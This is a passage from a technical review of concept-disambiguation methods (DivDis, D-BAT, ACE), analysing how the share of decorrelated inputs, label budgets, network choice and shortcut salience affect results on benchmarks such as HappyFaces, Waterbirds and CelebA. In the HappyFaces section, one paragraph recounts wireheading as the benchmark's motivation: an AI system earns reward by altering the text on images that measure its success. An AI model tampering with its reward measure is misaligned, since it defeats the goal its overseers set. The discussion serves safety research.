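and no test succeeds if a is below it. Higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary without being told r or μ. Putting a million scores into the formula gives a minimum gap of about 2.1 standard deviations for a subgroup of 100 and about 3.1 for a subgroup of 10.

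These figures are only rough guides, because Donoho and Jin warn that the required sample can become enormous near the boundary. In one of their examples, β is 1/2 and a is 0.05, which is detectable in theory. But even with ten billion scores, the expected signal at its most informative point is 2.29, below their chance benchmark of 2.50.

Common subgroups are easier. In the running example, 100 of the 1,000 photographs are decorrelated, so β is 1/3, which falls in what statisticians call the dense case. According to *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019), higher criticism is optimal in that case too.

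### Why detection is easier than identification

Detecting a subgroup is not enough to identify its members. In the simulation with a million scores, the roughly 43 scores above 4.08 are strong evidence that a subgroup exists, but only about half of them come from it, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Donoho and Jin therefore identify a smaller region within the detectable one where the individual means can also be estimated.

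ACE needs something closer to identification, which is harder, because it gives pseudo-labels to particular photographs. The table is based on the assumptions that disagreement scores follow the same two normal distributions and that the program selects exactly the right number of photographs from the top of the ranking. It gives the share of the selection that would be truly decorrelated at a gap of 2.04 standard deviations, and the gap at which this share would reach 90%.

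| Mix rate | Truly decorrelated at a gap of 2.04 | Gap needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 62% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 33% | 4.4 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 5.0 |

For large collections, these figures do not depend on n. Ten times as many photographs at the same mix rate make it easier to detect that some are decorrelated, but the top of the ranking is no purer. The share and distinctness of the decorrelated photographs limit how well they can be identified. In the last column, when decorrelated inputs become 100 times rarer, from 10% to 0.1%, the necessary gap grows only from 3.6 to 5.0 standard deviations. A network that separates the concepts sharply could therefore cope with very rare inputs.

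Concept disambiguation is harder than the problem this theory solves. The theory starts with one score per input, while a diversification method has to learn the score, which changes with each training step. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the detection boundary well beyond normal distributions, but only for scores that are single numbers. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, and even for data with several, *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) describes it as unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give optimal tests.

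The theory also assumes that the distribution of ordinary scores is known, and small errors in that distribution can change the result substantially. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, tested whether any of 3,571 genes differed in activity between two types of leukaemia. The p-value for the whole set was about 0.00005 when they assumed normal scores, and about 0.01 when they estimated the ordinary distribution by shuffling the data. Aligned photographs in deployment may differ from the source data in lighting or camera, which could raise their disagreement scores for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

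No published work appears to apply sparse-mixture theory to concept disambiguation. The theory is best read as an optimistic guide to what a method could do if it already had a good disagreement score.

### How many labels it takes to choose a head

Once training has produced the heads, a person still has to choose one. Lee and colleagues give a bound on how many randomly chosen target inputs that person must label. Let there be N heads, and let Δ be the difference in error rate on the target data between the best head and the second best. With m random labels, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a head's measured error rate is off by more than Δ/2 to

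2 exp(−mΔ²/2).

If every head's measurement is within Δ/2 of the truth, the best head still comes out ahead. The chance that at least one of the N measurements is further off is at most N times the expression above. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ².

Suppose there are two heads, one matching each concept exactly, and the labels follow the expression. The expression head makes no errors. The caption head is wrong on every decorrelated photograph and right on every aligned one, so Δ equals the mix rate. For 95% confidence, the bound is 36 labels at a mix rate of 50%, 877 at 10% and about 87,600 at 1%.

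These numbers are far higher than necessary for such clean heads. The bound treats the two error rates as varying separately, although both heads give the same answer on every aligned photograph. If the labels are also correct, one labelled photograph on which the heads disagree is enough to choose between them. Finding one takes about 3/r random labels, while the bound grows with 1/r².

| Mix rate | Random labels, by the bound | Random labels to find one disagreement | Chosen labels |
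|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 877 | 29 | 1 |
| 1% | About 87,600 | 299 | 1 |

Label errors raise the requirement only a little. If 10% of labels are wrong, a majority vote over three labelled inputs on which the heads disagree picks the right head about 97% of the time, at any mix rate.

The last column assumes that the person labels a photograph on which the heads disagree, as in Lee and colleagues' default procedure. The rarity of decorrelated inputs then hardly matters for labelling. But the photographs are ranked by how much the heads disagree, so the ranking finds decorrelated ones only if training has already separated the concepts. If both heads rely on the caption, the highest-ranked photographs are ones on which they differ for incidental reasons.

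The selection step barely helped without a diversification term in one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons. They applied it to two independently trained networks on Waterbirds with complete correlation. Worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 34.8% for the plain ensemble and 82.4% for DivDis.

Random labels have two advantages that partly offset their drawbacks. Lee and colleagues note that a developer can collect them before training, because the choice of inputs does not depend on the heads. They can also expose a failure that chosen labels would miss. Two heads that both rely on the caption agree on a smiling face captioned SAD, so the photograph will not rank high for labelling. If a random sample included it, its label would show that both heads are wrong. At a mix rate of 1%, however, a sample of 100 contains only one such photograph on average.

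### Experiments on label efficiency

On the digit-and-photograph task, where one chosen label was enough, Lee and colleagues found that random labelling needed about 32. Digit and photograph are uncorrelated in the target data, so the mix rate is 50%, and five random labels should have been enough with perfect heads, but the heads were not perfect. If the better head is right about 75% of the time and the other is at chance, with independent errors, only half of the random labels distinguish between them, and a quarter of those match the wrong head's prediction, so it is unsurprising that the task needed a few dozen labels.

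They also tested whether diversification needs fewer labels than training on the labelled examples directly. They used versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with complete correlation, and gave each method between 4 and 128 labelled target examples. One alternative added these decorrelated examples to the source data for standard training. The other trained a standard network, then refitted its last layer on a set balanced across the four combinations of class and spurious attribute. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either alternative with 128. It was also more label-efficient than both when the examples to label were chosen at random.

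DivDis had the benefit of unlabelled target data, which the alternatives did not use. But the alternatives received examples selected by combination, which someone has to find first. At a mix rate of 1%, finding 128 decorrelated examples by random labelling would take about 12,800 labels.

The saving may not carry over to such low mix rates, though. Daniels and colleagues say the benchmarks they use, including Waterbirds and CelebA, typically have default mix rates close to 50%. At that level, DivDis's target term is near its best case, and labeling inputs at random quickly turns up disagreements.

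## Experiments that vary the share of decorrelated inputs

Most tests of diversification methods use whatever mix rate the benchmark has, but researchers have varied it in three sets of experiments. Aligned AI, a company that works on concept disambiguation, did so in 2022 with HappyFaces, a collection of captioned faces like those in the running example. Benoit and colleagues used composite images and celebrity portraits, and Daniels and colleagues used six data sets. The results agree on which mix rates suit DivDis and D-BAT, but provide much less evidence about mix rates below 10%.

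### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI described the task in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022). Entrants receive labelled photographs in which expression and caption are completely correlated, and unlabelled photographs of all four combinations. Their algorithm trains once on the whole collection, without any information about which combination an unlabelled photograph belongs to, and must produce both an expression classifier and a caption classifier. It is scored on a validation set with equal numbers of each combination, and Aligned AI kept back a similar test set.

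Stuart Armstrong, who helped create the benchmark, explained the thinking behind it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The faces began as a toy model of wireheading, in which an AI system gets its reward by interfering with the measure of success. In Armstrong's example, the reward depends on images labelled happy or sad, and the system then becomes able to change the text on the images it produces. Expression and text had always agreed until then, so there had been no need to distinguish them. Armstrong wants the system to respond by generating several candidates for what its reward could mean. Such a system might have few decorrelated images at first, so it matters how many a method needs.

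HappyFaces measures this with two scores. The first is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers label more than 90% of the test photographs correctly. The second is the average accuracy over mix rates from 0% to 30%, where 1 means perfect accuracy throughout.

Aligned AI compared DivDis with two of its own methods, unpublished at the time, called "extrapolate" and a variant tuned for low mix rates. The best results it reported were an accuracy of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over the whole range. DivDis tended to work best at a mix rate of around 50%, outside that range.

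Two identical heads score 0.75, so 0.925 is 70% of the way from complete failure to a perfect score. If the classifiers made no mistakes on aligned photographs, they classified 85% of the decorrelated ones correctly. That is a good result for a mix rate of 10%, but it is a single figure without error bars. The announcement gives shares of photographs rather than counts, so it does not show how many decorrelated photographs the method had.

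The average is harder to interpret, because no method can separate the concepts reliably at a mix rate of 0%. Suppose that a method works perfectly above some threshold and scores 0.75 below it. Its average over the range would be

1 − 0.25 × (threshold / 30%).

| Threshold | Average from 0% to 30% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.917 |
| 3% | 0.975 |
| 1% | 0.992 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 |

A method that failed completely below 10% could therefore beat the reported average of 0.903. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% would also add less than 0.01 to the average, even though it would make a large practical difference.

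Beyond these two scores, Aligned AI ultimately wanted a method that could notice the ambiguity from a single image, or even from a hypothetical image that the system predicts. Armstrong's comments in the AXRP interview suggest why this is difficult. He describes images with one handwritten digit above another, where the digits are always both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could use hundreds, since the upper left curve of a zero is enough to recognise it. If the unlabelled data include many images with a zero above a one, then top and bottom are the useful features to separate. If they include many images in which the left and right halves of a digit don't match, other features are more useful. A single image gives a method very little evidence for choosing among so many possible splits.

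### Clustering as an alternative

One reader replied to Aligned AI's post that the task looked more like clustering (sorting unlabelled data into groups) than a problem of unfamiliar inputs. A naive solution would first sort the unlabelled photographs into four clusters. The labelled photographs would show which two clusters contain smiling HAPPY faces and unsmiling SAD ones. The remaining two clusters could be divided between the labels in two ways. Grouping the smiling SAD faces with the smiling HAPPY ones would produce an expression classifier, while grouping the unsmiling HAPPY faces with the smiling HAPPY ones would produce a caption classifier.

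The reader did not expect this method to win the benchmark, because its first step ignores the labels. A semi-supervised method should do better, because it uses the labelled photographs to learn what two of the clusters look like. The reader added that if clustering did badly, this might be a sign that two classifiers are too few to prepare for every way the features could split.

Seeing the task as clustering does not remove the difficulty with rare inputs, as a small calculation shows. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, minimises the total squared distance between the inputs and the centres of their clusters. In the running example it ought to find two clusters of 450 photographs and two of 50. But it could also merge one group of 50 with a neighbouring group of 450, and use the spare cluster to split the other large group by something irrelevant, such as lighting. If the centres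 of the merged groups are a distance d apart, merging adds

(450 × 50 / 500) × d² = 45d²

to the total. If lighting follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, splitting a large group down the middle saves about 0.64 × 450 × σ², or 286σ². The correct clusters are better only if d is more than about 2.5σ. At a mix rate of 1%, d would have to be more than about 8σ. Simple clustering therefore needs concepts that stand out more and more strongly as decorrelated inputs become rarer.

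Commenters on the post also discussed a way to cheat. The caption occupies the lower part of each photograph, so an entrant could crop the images and train one network on the text and another on the face. The commenters agreed that this would defeat the benchmark's purpose, because it relies on already knowing the two features. One pointed out that a customer would still want a commercial product to use such knowledge. The creators replied that they intended the benchmark as a toy model of automatic monitoring, which would assist engineers who do know the domain.

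### A contest at a mix rate of 50%

A reader who was planning a hackathon asked whether a single mix rate, such as 10%, would be enough. The reply suggested two challenges, one at 50% and one at 10%. In early 2023 the organisation EffiSciences launched a contest in France, which it said was inspired by HappyFaces. The contest used only the 50% rate.

The contest page, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), describes portraits of young and old people with the word "young" or "old" written across them. In the 20,000 labelled portraits, the word always matches the person's age. The unlabelled set has about 70,000 portraits, split equally among the four combinations of age and word, so about 35,000 are decorrelated inputs. The score is the accuracy on age alone, so a classifier that relied on the word would get 50%.

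DivDis reached 64% when EffiSciences trained it on a subset of these portraits. It reached 97% on a practice data set that replaces age with hair colour, which EffiSciences describes as a much simpler feature to classify. Plentiful decorrelated inputs don't guarantee success. A mix rate of 50% with balanced labels is the best case for DivDis's loss, so the weak result on age must have some other cause.

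### Where DivDis and D-BAT work best

Benoit and colleagues varied the mix rate over its whole range. They used the digit-and-photograph task and a version with coats and dresses instead of cars and trucks. In both, the digit and the photograph were completely correlated in the source data. They gave a chosen share of the unlabelled images the source pairing and the rest the opposite pairing. After training LeNet, a small image network with five main layers, they tested the better head on balanced data. The vehicle or garment determined the correct label, so a head that used only the digit would score 50%.

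D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100%, and DivDis at 50%, whether its heads trained together or in sequence. At other rates, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. The pattern was similar for vehicles and clothing. Below 50%, all the methods did worse as the mix rate fell, approaching chance as decorrelated inputs disappeared.

Two effects contribute to this decline. The losses assume too much disagreement, and the data contain less and less information about how the concepts differ. A better loss could correct only the first effect. Neither DivDis nor D-BAT is designed for low mix rates when labels are balanced, so an experiment with only these methods cannot separate the two effects.

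The main experiments also weighted disagreement heavily, at 5 for D-BAT and 50 for both versions of DivDis, because Benoit and colleagues wanted to see what happens when a method fully optimises its diversity objective. Such weights could be especially harmful at low mix rates. In the simplified calculation for D-BAT given earlier, with a weight of 5 and a mix rate of 10%, the second network would assign a probability of only 18% to the correct label of an aligned input.

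They therefore tried other weights. Larger weights generally gave better accuracy, and the pattern barely changed when they chose the best weight separately for each mix rate. This is evidence that a small weight would not fix D-BAT's performance when decorrelated inputs are rare, at least for this network and these images. The test also favored D-BAT, because they chose the weights using a balanced, labeled validation set, which a developer would not normally have. Training more than two heads did not make up for an unsuitable mix rate either.

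Benoit and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on CelebA portraits, with hair colour as the intended concept and gender as the shortcut. The table gives average test accuracy on hair colour.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again does best at the expected mix rate, but the differences between 50% and 100% are small. D-BAT scores 1.8 points lower at 50% than at 100%, and DivDis-Seq scores 1.3 points lower at 100% than at 50%. At 100%, which should favour D-BAT, the two methods are level to within their margins of error. Removing decorrelated inputs from the unlabelled data entirely has a much larger effect on these portraits. It lowers D-BAT's result by 10.0 points from its best and DivDis-Seq's by 12.9.

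Accuracy at a 0% mix rate is also well above 50%. A network that used only gender would be wrong on every dark-haired woman and every blond man, so unless such people were rare in the test data, the networks must have used hair colour to some extent without any help from the target data. Accuracy rises by about 8 points for D-BAT and 13 for DivDis-Seq between mix rates of 0% and 50%, but the experiment tested no rates in between, so the table doesn't show whether most of the gain comes at 1%, 10% or 40%.

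### ACE at five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues tested whether a loss with an adjustable assumption does better at the low end. They compared ACE 0.1, ACE 0.5, DivDis and D-BAT at mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The six data sets all had complete correlation in the source data:

- points on a two-dimensional grid
- handwritten digits joined to pictures of clothing
- handwritten digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks
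- Waterbirds
- CelebA
- Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for contradiction

With three random seeds for each configuration, this makes 360 training runs, or 18 for each method at each mix rate. The image experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and the text experiments used BERT, a standard language model. The main score was the average accuracy on both concepts, minus the accuracy of standard training.

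ACE 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 10%. ACE 0.5 did best at 50%, 75% and 100%, but poorly at 10% and 25%, where its assumed lower bound was too high. DivDis again peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. The evidence for these two peaks is solid, because Benoit and colleagues had already found them with a different network and score.

At 10%, ACE 0.1 was more accurate than DivDis and D-BAT even though every method had the same target data, which shows that the loss functions of DivDis and D-BAT were part of the problem at low mix rates. Daniels and colleagues pool all six data sets in their box plots of accuracy, so the ranking of the methods is easier to establish than the size of ACE 0.1's lead on any particular task.

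The design of one data set favors ACE. Lee and colleagues spread the points of their grid evenly over a square, but Daniels and colleagues gathered them in four tight clusters, which leaves wide gaps where ACE tends to draw its boundaries. Captions and expressions may divide photographs into groups that are just as clearly separated, but age is less likely to because it varies continuously.

D-BAT had a low median at every mix rate. Even at 100%, where its loss is proper, it did worse than ACE 0.5. Daniels and colleagues think the likely reason is that some of the data sets have two similarly simple concepts, so D-BAT's first network tends to blend them. On the grid, for example, neither coordinate is simpler than the other.

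The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to D-BAT at low mix rates. Daniels and colleagues chose the weight on disagreement at each data set's default mix rate, usually close to 50%, and kept it for the other rates. For D-BAT, they used weights from 0.01 to 0.3. Their first experiments had shown little variation in the best settings, but they also say that D-BAT's best weight should depend on the mix rate and that they had no principled way to tune it without labels. Benoit and colleagues tuned separately for each mix rate, which makes this a less likely explanation for D-BAT's weakness, although they used a smaller network.

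### When more decorrelated inputs make matters worse

ACE 0.1 became less accurate as the mix rate rose above 10%. This is surprising at first, because its assumed lower bound is correct at all five mix rates and the unlabelled data contain more information about the two concepts as the mix rate rises.

This is probably because ACE 0.1 requires too little disagreement at high mix rates. It selects six or seven inputs from each batch of 64. At a mix rate of 10%, the batch contains about that many decorrelated inputs, so nearly all of them can receive pseudo-labels. At 100%, about nine in ten receive none. The heads can then meet the requirement by disagreeing on the clearest cases while agreeing on most of the others.

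A developer therefore cannot set a very low bound just to be safe. Daniels and colleagues conclude that ACE outperforms the earlier methods when the bound is correct and fairly close to the true mix rate.

Raising the bound gradually during training makes the choice of bound matter less. When Daniels and colleagues used the full bound from the start instead, ACE 0.5 did substantially worse at low mix rates. The gradual schedule helped ACE 0.1 only modestly.

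The schedule could help because it gives the heads time to separate the concepts on truly decorrelated inputs. With a final bound of 50% and a true mix rate of 10%, the bound does not exceed the true rate during the first fifth of the schedule. If the heads separate the concepts in that time, the source labels and what the heads have already learned may help keep them from fitting the false pseudo-labels that follow. But the schedule is coarse, because the image networks trained for only five passes through the data and the bound changed once per pass. If the bound rose over all five passes, the network would train for one pass with no target term and one with a bound of 10% before the bound exceeded the true rate.

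### How the results differ between data sets

The results for individual data sets mostly follow the pooled pattern. The two exceptions are Waterbirds and CelebA, where DivDis was more accurate on the intended concept than on the shortcut, although standard training favors the shortcut on both. Daniels and colleagues point out this result but do not explain it. Because of it, DivDis looks better in experiments that score only the intended concept, as Benoit and colleagues' do, than in experiments that also score the shortcut.

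The other exception concerns worst-group accuracy on the intended concept. By this measure, ACE 0.5 was at least roughly as good as every other method on Waterbirds, CelebA and Multi-NLI across the range of mix rates, including 10%, where it assumes five times the actual share of decorrelated inputs.

The choice of score could explain part of this. One head might be right on 80% of inputs in every combination, and another on 99% of aligned inputs but only 60% of decorrelated ones. Their average accuracies would be almost the same, at 80% and 79.5%, but their worst-group accuracies would be 80% and 60%. Pushing too hard for disagreement can lower accuracy on aligned inputs, and worst-group accuracy does not reflect this loss until the aligned inputs become the worst group. A developer who cares mainly about the hardest cases might therefore prefer a higher bound than one who wants two clean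 classifiers.

### Rare combinations within a mix rate of 10%

In the three more realistic data sets, the two decorrelated combinations are unequal in size, and Daniels and colleagues preserved their proportions when they changed the mix rate. So at an overall mix rate of 10%, the rarer combination makes up much less than 10% of the inputs. The table shows this combination for each data set and the chance that a random batch of 64 contains at least one example of it.

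| Data set | Rarer combination | Share of target data | Batches with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 2% | 73% |
| Multi-NLI | Negation without contradiction | 0.6% | 32% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.2% | 12% |

Accuracy differed significantly between the aggregated version of ACE, which suits data like these, and the version with separate quotas. A user of ACE therefore needs some idea of how common the decorrelated inputs are and how evenly they divide.

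A method might not need examples of both combinations. In CelebA at a mix rate of 10%, dark-haired women make up 9.8% of the target data. Two heads that learned to disagree on these women, one by using hair colour and the other by using gender, would also handle blond men correctly without having seen any.

However, dark-haired women alone do not fully determine the two concepts. Label 1 means "blond" for hair colour and "woman" for gender. One head could output 1 only for blond women, while the other outputs 1 for anyone who is blond or female. Both heads fit the source data, which contain only blond women and dark-haired men. On dark-haired women, the first head matches a hair-colour classifier and the second matches a gender classifier. If the target data contained no blond men, this pair would therefore have the same loss as the true hair-colour and gender classifiers under any of the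 three methods.

Both heads would be wrong about blond men. On a test set that weights the four combinations equally, each would score 75%, no better on average than a pair of heads that had not separated the concepts. On a test set with CelebA's usual proportions, the mistake would barely lower their scores, because blond men are so rare. A network may well find plain hair colour easier to learn than the combined rule, but only the blond men in the target data can exclude the combined rule.

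The overall mix rate therefore doesn't fully describe the data available to a method. A method that succeeds on CelebA at a mix rate of 10% might be relying almost entirely on the common combination, and its success would then not show that it can learn from a group that makes up 0.2% of the data.

### Mix rates below 10%

The next table compares the experiments at the low end.

| Data | Mix rates | Lowest nonzero rate with a stated result | Result at that rate |
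|---|---|---|---|
| HappyFaces | 0% to 30% | 10% | 92.5% accuracy |
| Digits with vehicles or clothing | 0% to 100% | 50% | Best rate for DivDis |
| CelebA, hair colour only | 0%, 50%, 100% | 50% | 82.8% (D-BAT), 86.1% (DivDis-Seq) |
| Six data sets, both concepts | 10% to 100% | 10% | ACE 0.1 ranks first |

Benoit and colleagues' curves for digits continue below 50%, but their text describes only the general decline there. In HappyFaces, 10% was the lowest mix rate at which a method passed 90% accuracy, so no method passed 90% at any lower rate that Aligned AI tried. Daniels and colleagues did not test any mix rate below 10%. None of the three groups reports an accuracy at 5%, 1% or 0.1%.

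These results do not establish 10% as the lowest share at which disambiguation is possible. The two results at that rate come from different data and scoring rules, and HappyFaces is not among the six data sets on which Daniels and colleagues tested ACE. The later results also do not show how accuracy changes just below 10%, where it might fall gradually or abruptly.

The two results are also not independent of each other. Aligned AI built HappyFaces and reported the record for its own algorithm. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who helped create the benchmark, also helped develop ACE, which has a patent pending. Aligned AI partly funded that work. Benoit and colleagues did not help create DivDis or D-BAT, but they did not test ACE. The evidence that a method can work at a mix rate of 10% therefore comes from people with an interest in the method, while the evidence on where DivDis and D-BAT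 work best has outside support.

The experiments also don't separate the effect of a low share of decorrelated images from the effect of a low number of them. In Benoit and colleagues' design, moving an image from the decorrelated pairings to the aligned ones reduced both. The two can differ widely. Aligned AI's goal is to learn from a single image, which would be a mix rate of 100% if that image were the entire target set and 0.1% if it were one of 1,000.

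Three target sets would be enough to separate the effect of the share of decorrelated photographs from the effect of their number. The first would have 100 decorrelated photographs among 1,000, the second 100 among 10,000, and the third 1,000 among 10,000. A drop in accuracy from the first to the second would be due to the share, and a gain from the first to the third would be due to the number. The experiment could not include ACE with its published batch size and separate quotas, because at the second set's mix rate of 1% any correct bound gives a quota of zero. Including ACE would require larger batches for all three sets, or the aggregated version of the loss.

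## How the model, the shortcut and the number of concepts change the requirement

A complete curve of accuracy against mix rate would apply to only one network, one pair of concepts and one kind of source data. Changing any of these at a fixed mix rate can change accuracy by tens of percentage points, so no single mix rate is enough for every task.

### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues ran D-BAT and DivDis with ten combinations of network and pretraining. Eight of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and two started from random weights. One task was the completely correlated version of Waterbirds. The other was Office-Home, in which a classifier sorts pictures of objects into 65 categories. Its source data are product photographs and clip art, and its target data are ordinary photographs.

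The table gives six of the ten combinations, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and average accuracy for Office-Home. ViT stands for vision transformer, and MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways of pretraining on images without labels.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labelled images | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
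| ViT, labelled images | 57.2% | 22.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 36.1% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT, MAE | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 47.6% | 11.2% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, none | 15.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% |

The best network beats the runner-up by about 10 to 21 points, although every network had the same target data. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which network would do best. The MAE transformer was the most accurate on ImageNet but was never the best on these tasks.

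The Waterbirds results are more relevant to the mix rate because the unlabelled data made more difference there. On Office-Home, the best transformer scored 75.9% with standard training and 79.2% with D-BAT, so standard training already explains most of the differences in scores. On Waterbirds, D-BAT raised the same transformer's score from 33.1% to 57.2%.

Adding heads did not make up for a worse network. With MoCo-v2 pretraining, DivDis scored 49.4% on Waterbirds with two heads and 48.4% with five. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few, even on the pretrained ResNet-50. Benoit and colleagues suspect the loss becomes hard to optimise because it averages over every pair of heads, and 64 heads form 2,016 pairs.

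They also tested networks that had not been pretrained, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The intended concept split the classes into two groups of five, and the shortcut was an artificial labelling. Half of the target images were decorrelated, which is ideal for DivDis's loss, but DivDis reached only 57.3% and D-BAT 60.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The heads had learned rules that suited the network instead of the intended rule.

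Small differences in accuracy on these tasks mean little. DivDis with a pretrained ResNet-50 scored 70.5% on Waterbirds in the comparison above, 81.3% in another experiment by Benoit and colleagues, and 82.4% in Lee and colleagues' own tests.

### Target data that suit one network and not another

Benoit and colleagues also built a case in which the unlabelled data determine which network works. They gave CIFAR-10 images two artificial labellings. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple fully connected network, learns one of them more readily than the intended concept, while a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, learns the other more readily. Both labellings agree with the intended concept on the roughly 12,000 source images, so each network had its own shortcut.

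The target data were about 24,000 images, in two versions. In each version, the intended concept contradicts one network's shortcut on every image and the other network's shortcut on half. Benoit and colleagues trained D-BAT with each network on each version and tested it on held-out images of the same kind.

| Shortcut contradicted on every target image | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
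| The ResNet-18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT rewards complete disagreement, which explains the reversal. If the first network's shortcut is always wrong on the target data, a second network that always disagrees with it gives the intended answers. If the shortcut is wrong on only half of the images, the second network is wrong on the other half and scores about 50%.

In both versions, at least two of the three labellings disagree on every image, so the mix rate is 100% under the definition for several concepts. D-BAT depends more narrowly on how often the intended concept disagrees with the shortcut that the first network has learned, and that varies with the network. When Benoit and colleagues gradually changed one version into the other, each network's accuracy changed roughly linearly.

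The experiment shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how often one would happen by chance, because Benoit and colleagues chose the shortcuts and images to produce it. The effect was weaker when they replaced the MLP with a vision transformer. The transformer scored 76.4% against the ResNet-18's 58.1% on the data that suited the transformer, and 68.1% against 79.0% on the data that suited the ResNet-18. Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis to behave similarly but did not test it. One remedy they suggest is to give each head a different architecture or pretraining, so that the heads do not all have the same biases.

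### How simple the shortcut is

Daniels and colleagues argue that D-BAT also needs one concept to be clearly simpler than the other. Otherwise its first network tends to learn a blend of the two, and its second network tends to learn the opposite blend. Raising the mix rate cannot fix this, because the first network trains only on the source data.

Daniels and colleagues' results on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete, support this explanation. D-BAT averaged 60.2% accuracy on birds when both networks had bird labels. Its accuracy rose to 89.6% when one network had background labels. The background labels changed the bird accuracy of DivDis and ACE by no more than one point, so D-BAT probably gained because its first network learned a cleaner concept. The size of the gain is uncertain because D-BAT's accuracy without the background labels varied by ±19.4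 points.

DivDis and ACE train their heads together and do not need one concept to be simpler, but a very simple shortcut could still make the intended concept hard to find. Lee and colleagues tested this with points in a square, where half of the target points were decorrelated. They added noise to the coordinate that determines the intended concept, so that the intended boundary misclassified some source points. DivDis still found both boundaries, which is encouraging, but with only two coordinates the heads have few other rules to learn. EffiSciences' contest, where DivDis struggled to learn age, is a harder case.

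### Salient features in language models

Other kinds of methods can also settle on the wrong feature when decorrelated data are plentiful. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested ways of getting a language model to judge whether statements are true when people cannot label the task reliably. In one test, each mathematics problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the researchers gave one of the two, chosen at random, a conspicuous feature. Depending on the run, the feature was extra punctuation, a change of tense, or a note in the prompt that a character agreed with the solution.

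Because the choice was random, the feature and correctness differ on about half of the solutions, which is a mix rate of 50% in the terms used for diversification. The character's agreement still lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with added punctuation, and within 2 points with a change of tense.

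Naturally occurring features had a stronger effect. One data set contains political statements whose factual accuracy is uncorrelated with their political leaning. With a prompt about accuracy, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combine many of the main directions of variation in the model's internal activations. In a set of online comments, most methods tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even with a prompt about explicitness.

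Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow whichever feature is most salient to the model. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the same results it is meant to explain.

Each of these methods produces a single classifier instead of training heads to disagree, so a person has no alternative to choose if the classifier has learned the wrong feature. Some prompt the model directly or give it its own earlier answers as examples. Others look for a direction in the model's activations along which "yes" and "no" answers to the same question get opposite scores. Another trains on labelled easy statements and relies on the result generalizing to harder ones.

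Source labels also give diversification methods some protection against learning irrelevant features, which most of the other methods lack. If a feature varies independently of the labels in the source data, a head that relies on it will misclassify many source examples. This protection fails for features that appear only after deployment. If no source photograph shows sunglasses but half of the target photographs do, two heads could learn to disagree about people in sunglasses without losing any accuracy on the source data.

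The study therefore does not test DivDis, D-BAT or ACE, but it does show that decorrelated inputs, however common, do not lead a method to the intended concept unless some part of the method uses them.

### More than two concepts

Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations, so F concepts have 2^F. The concepts all agree in two of these, which leaves 2^F − 2 decorrelated combinations. ACE divides the assumed lower bound among the decorrelated combinations, giving each a separate quota. The table shows how high the bound must be for each quota to be at least one input in a batch of 64.

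| Concepts | Decorrelated combinations | Lowest usable bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 4 | 14 | 21.9% |
| 5 | 30 | 46.9% |
| 6 | 62 | 96.9% |

These figures follow from the formula. Daniels and colleagues trained two heads in every experiment, so they did not test ACE with more. Larger batches or the aggregated version would ease the problem.

The overall mix rate also becomes less informative with more concepts. If four concepts have a mix rate of 10%, spread evenly over the 14 mixed combinations, any given pair of concepts disagrees on only 5.7% of inputs, and each mixed combination makes up 0.7%.

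A method may not need all 14 combinations. Suppose the data contains two kinds of input on which four concepts A, B, C and D disagree. On the first kind, A and B give the label 1 while C and D give 0. On the second, A and C give 1 while B and D give 0. Every pair of concepts disagrees on at least one kind, which is enough to show that the four concepts differ. But these inputs do not fully determine the concepts. As with the missing blond men in CelebA, the heads could learn combined rules that give wrong labels on the missing combinations.

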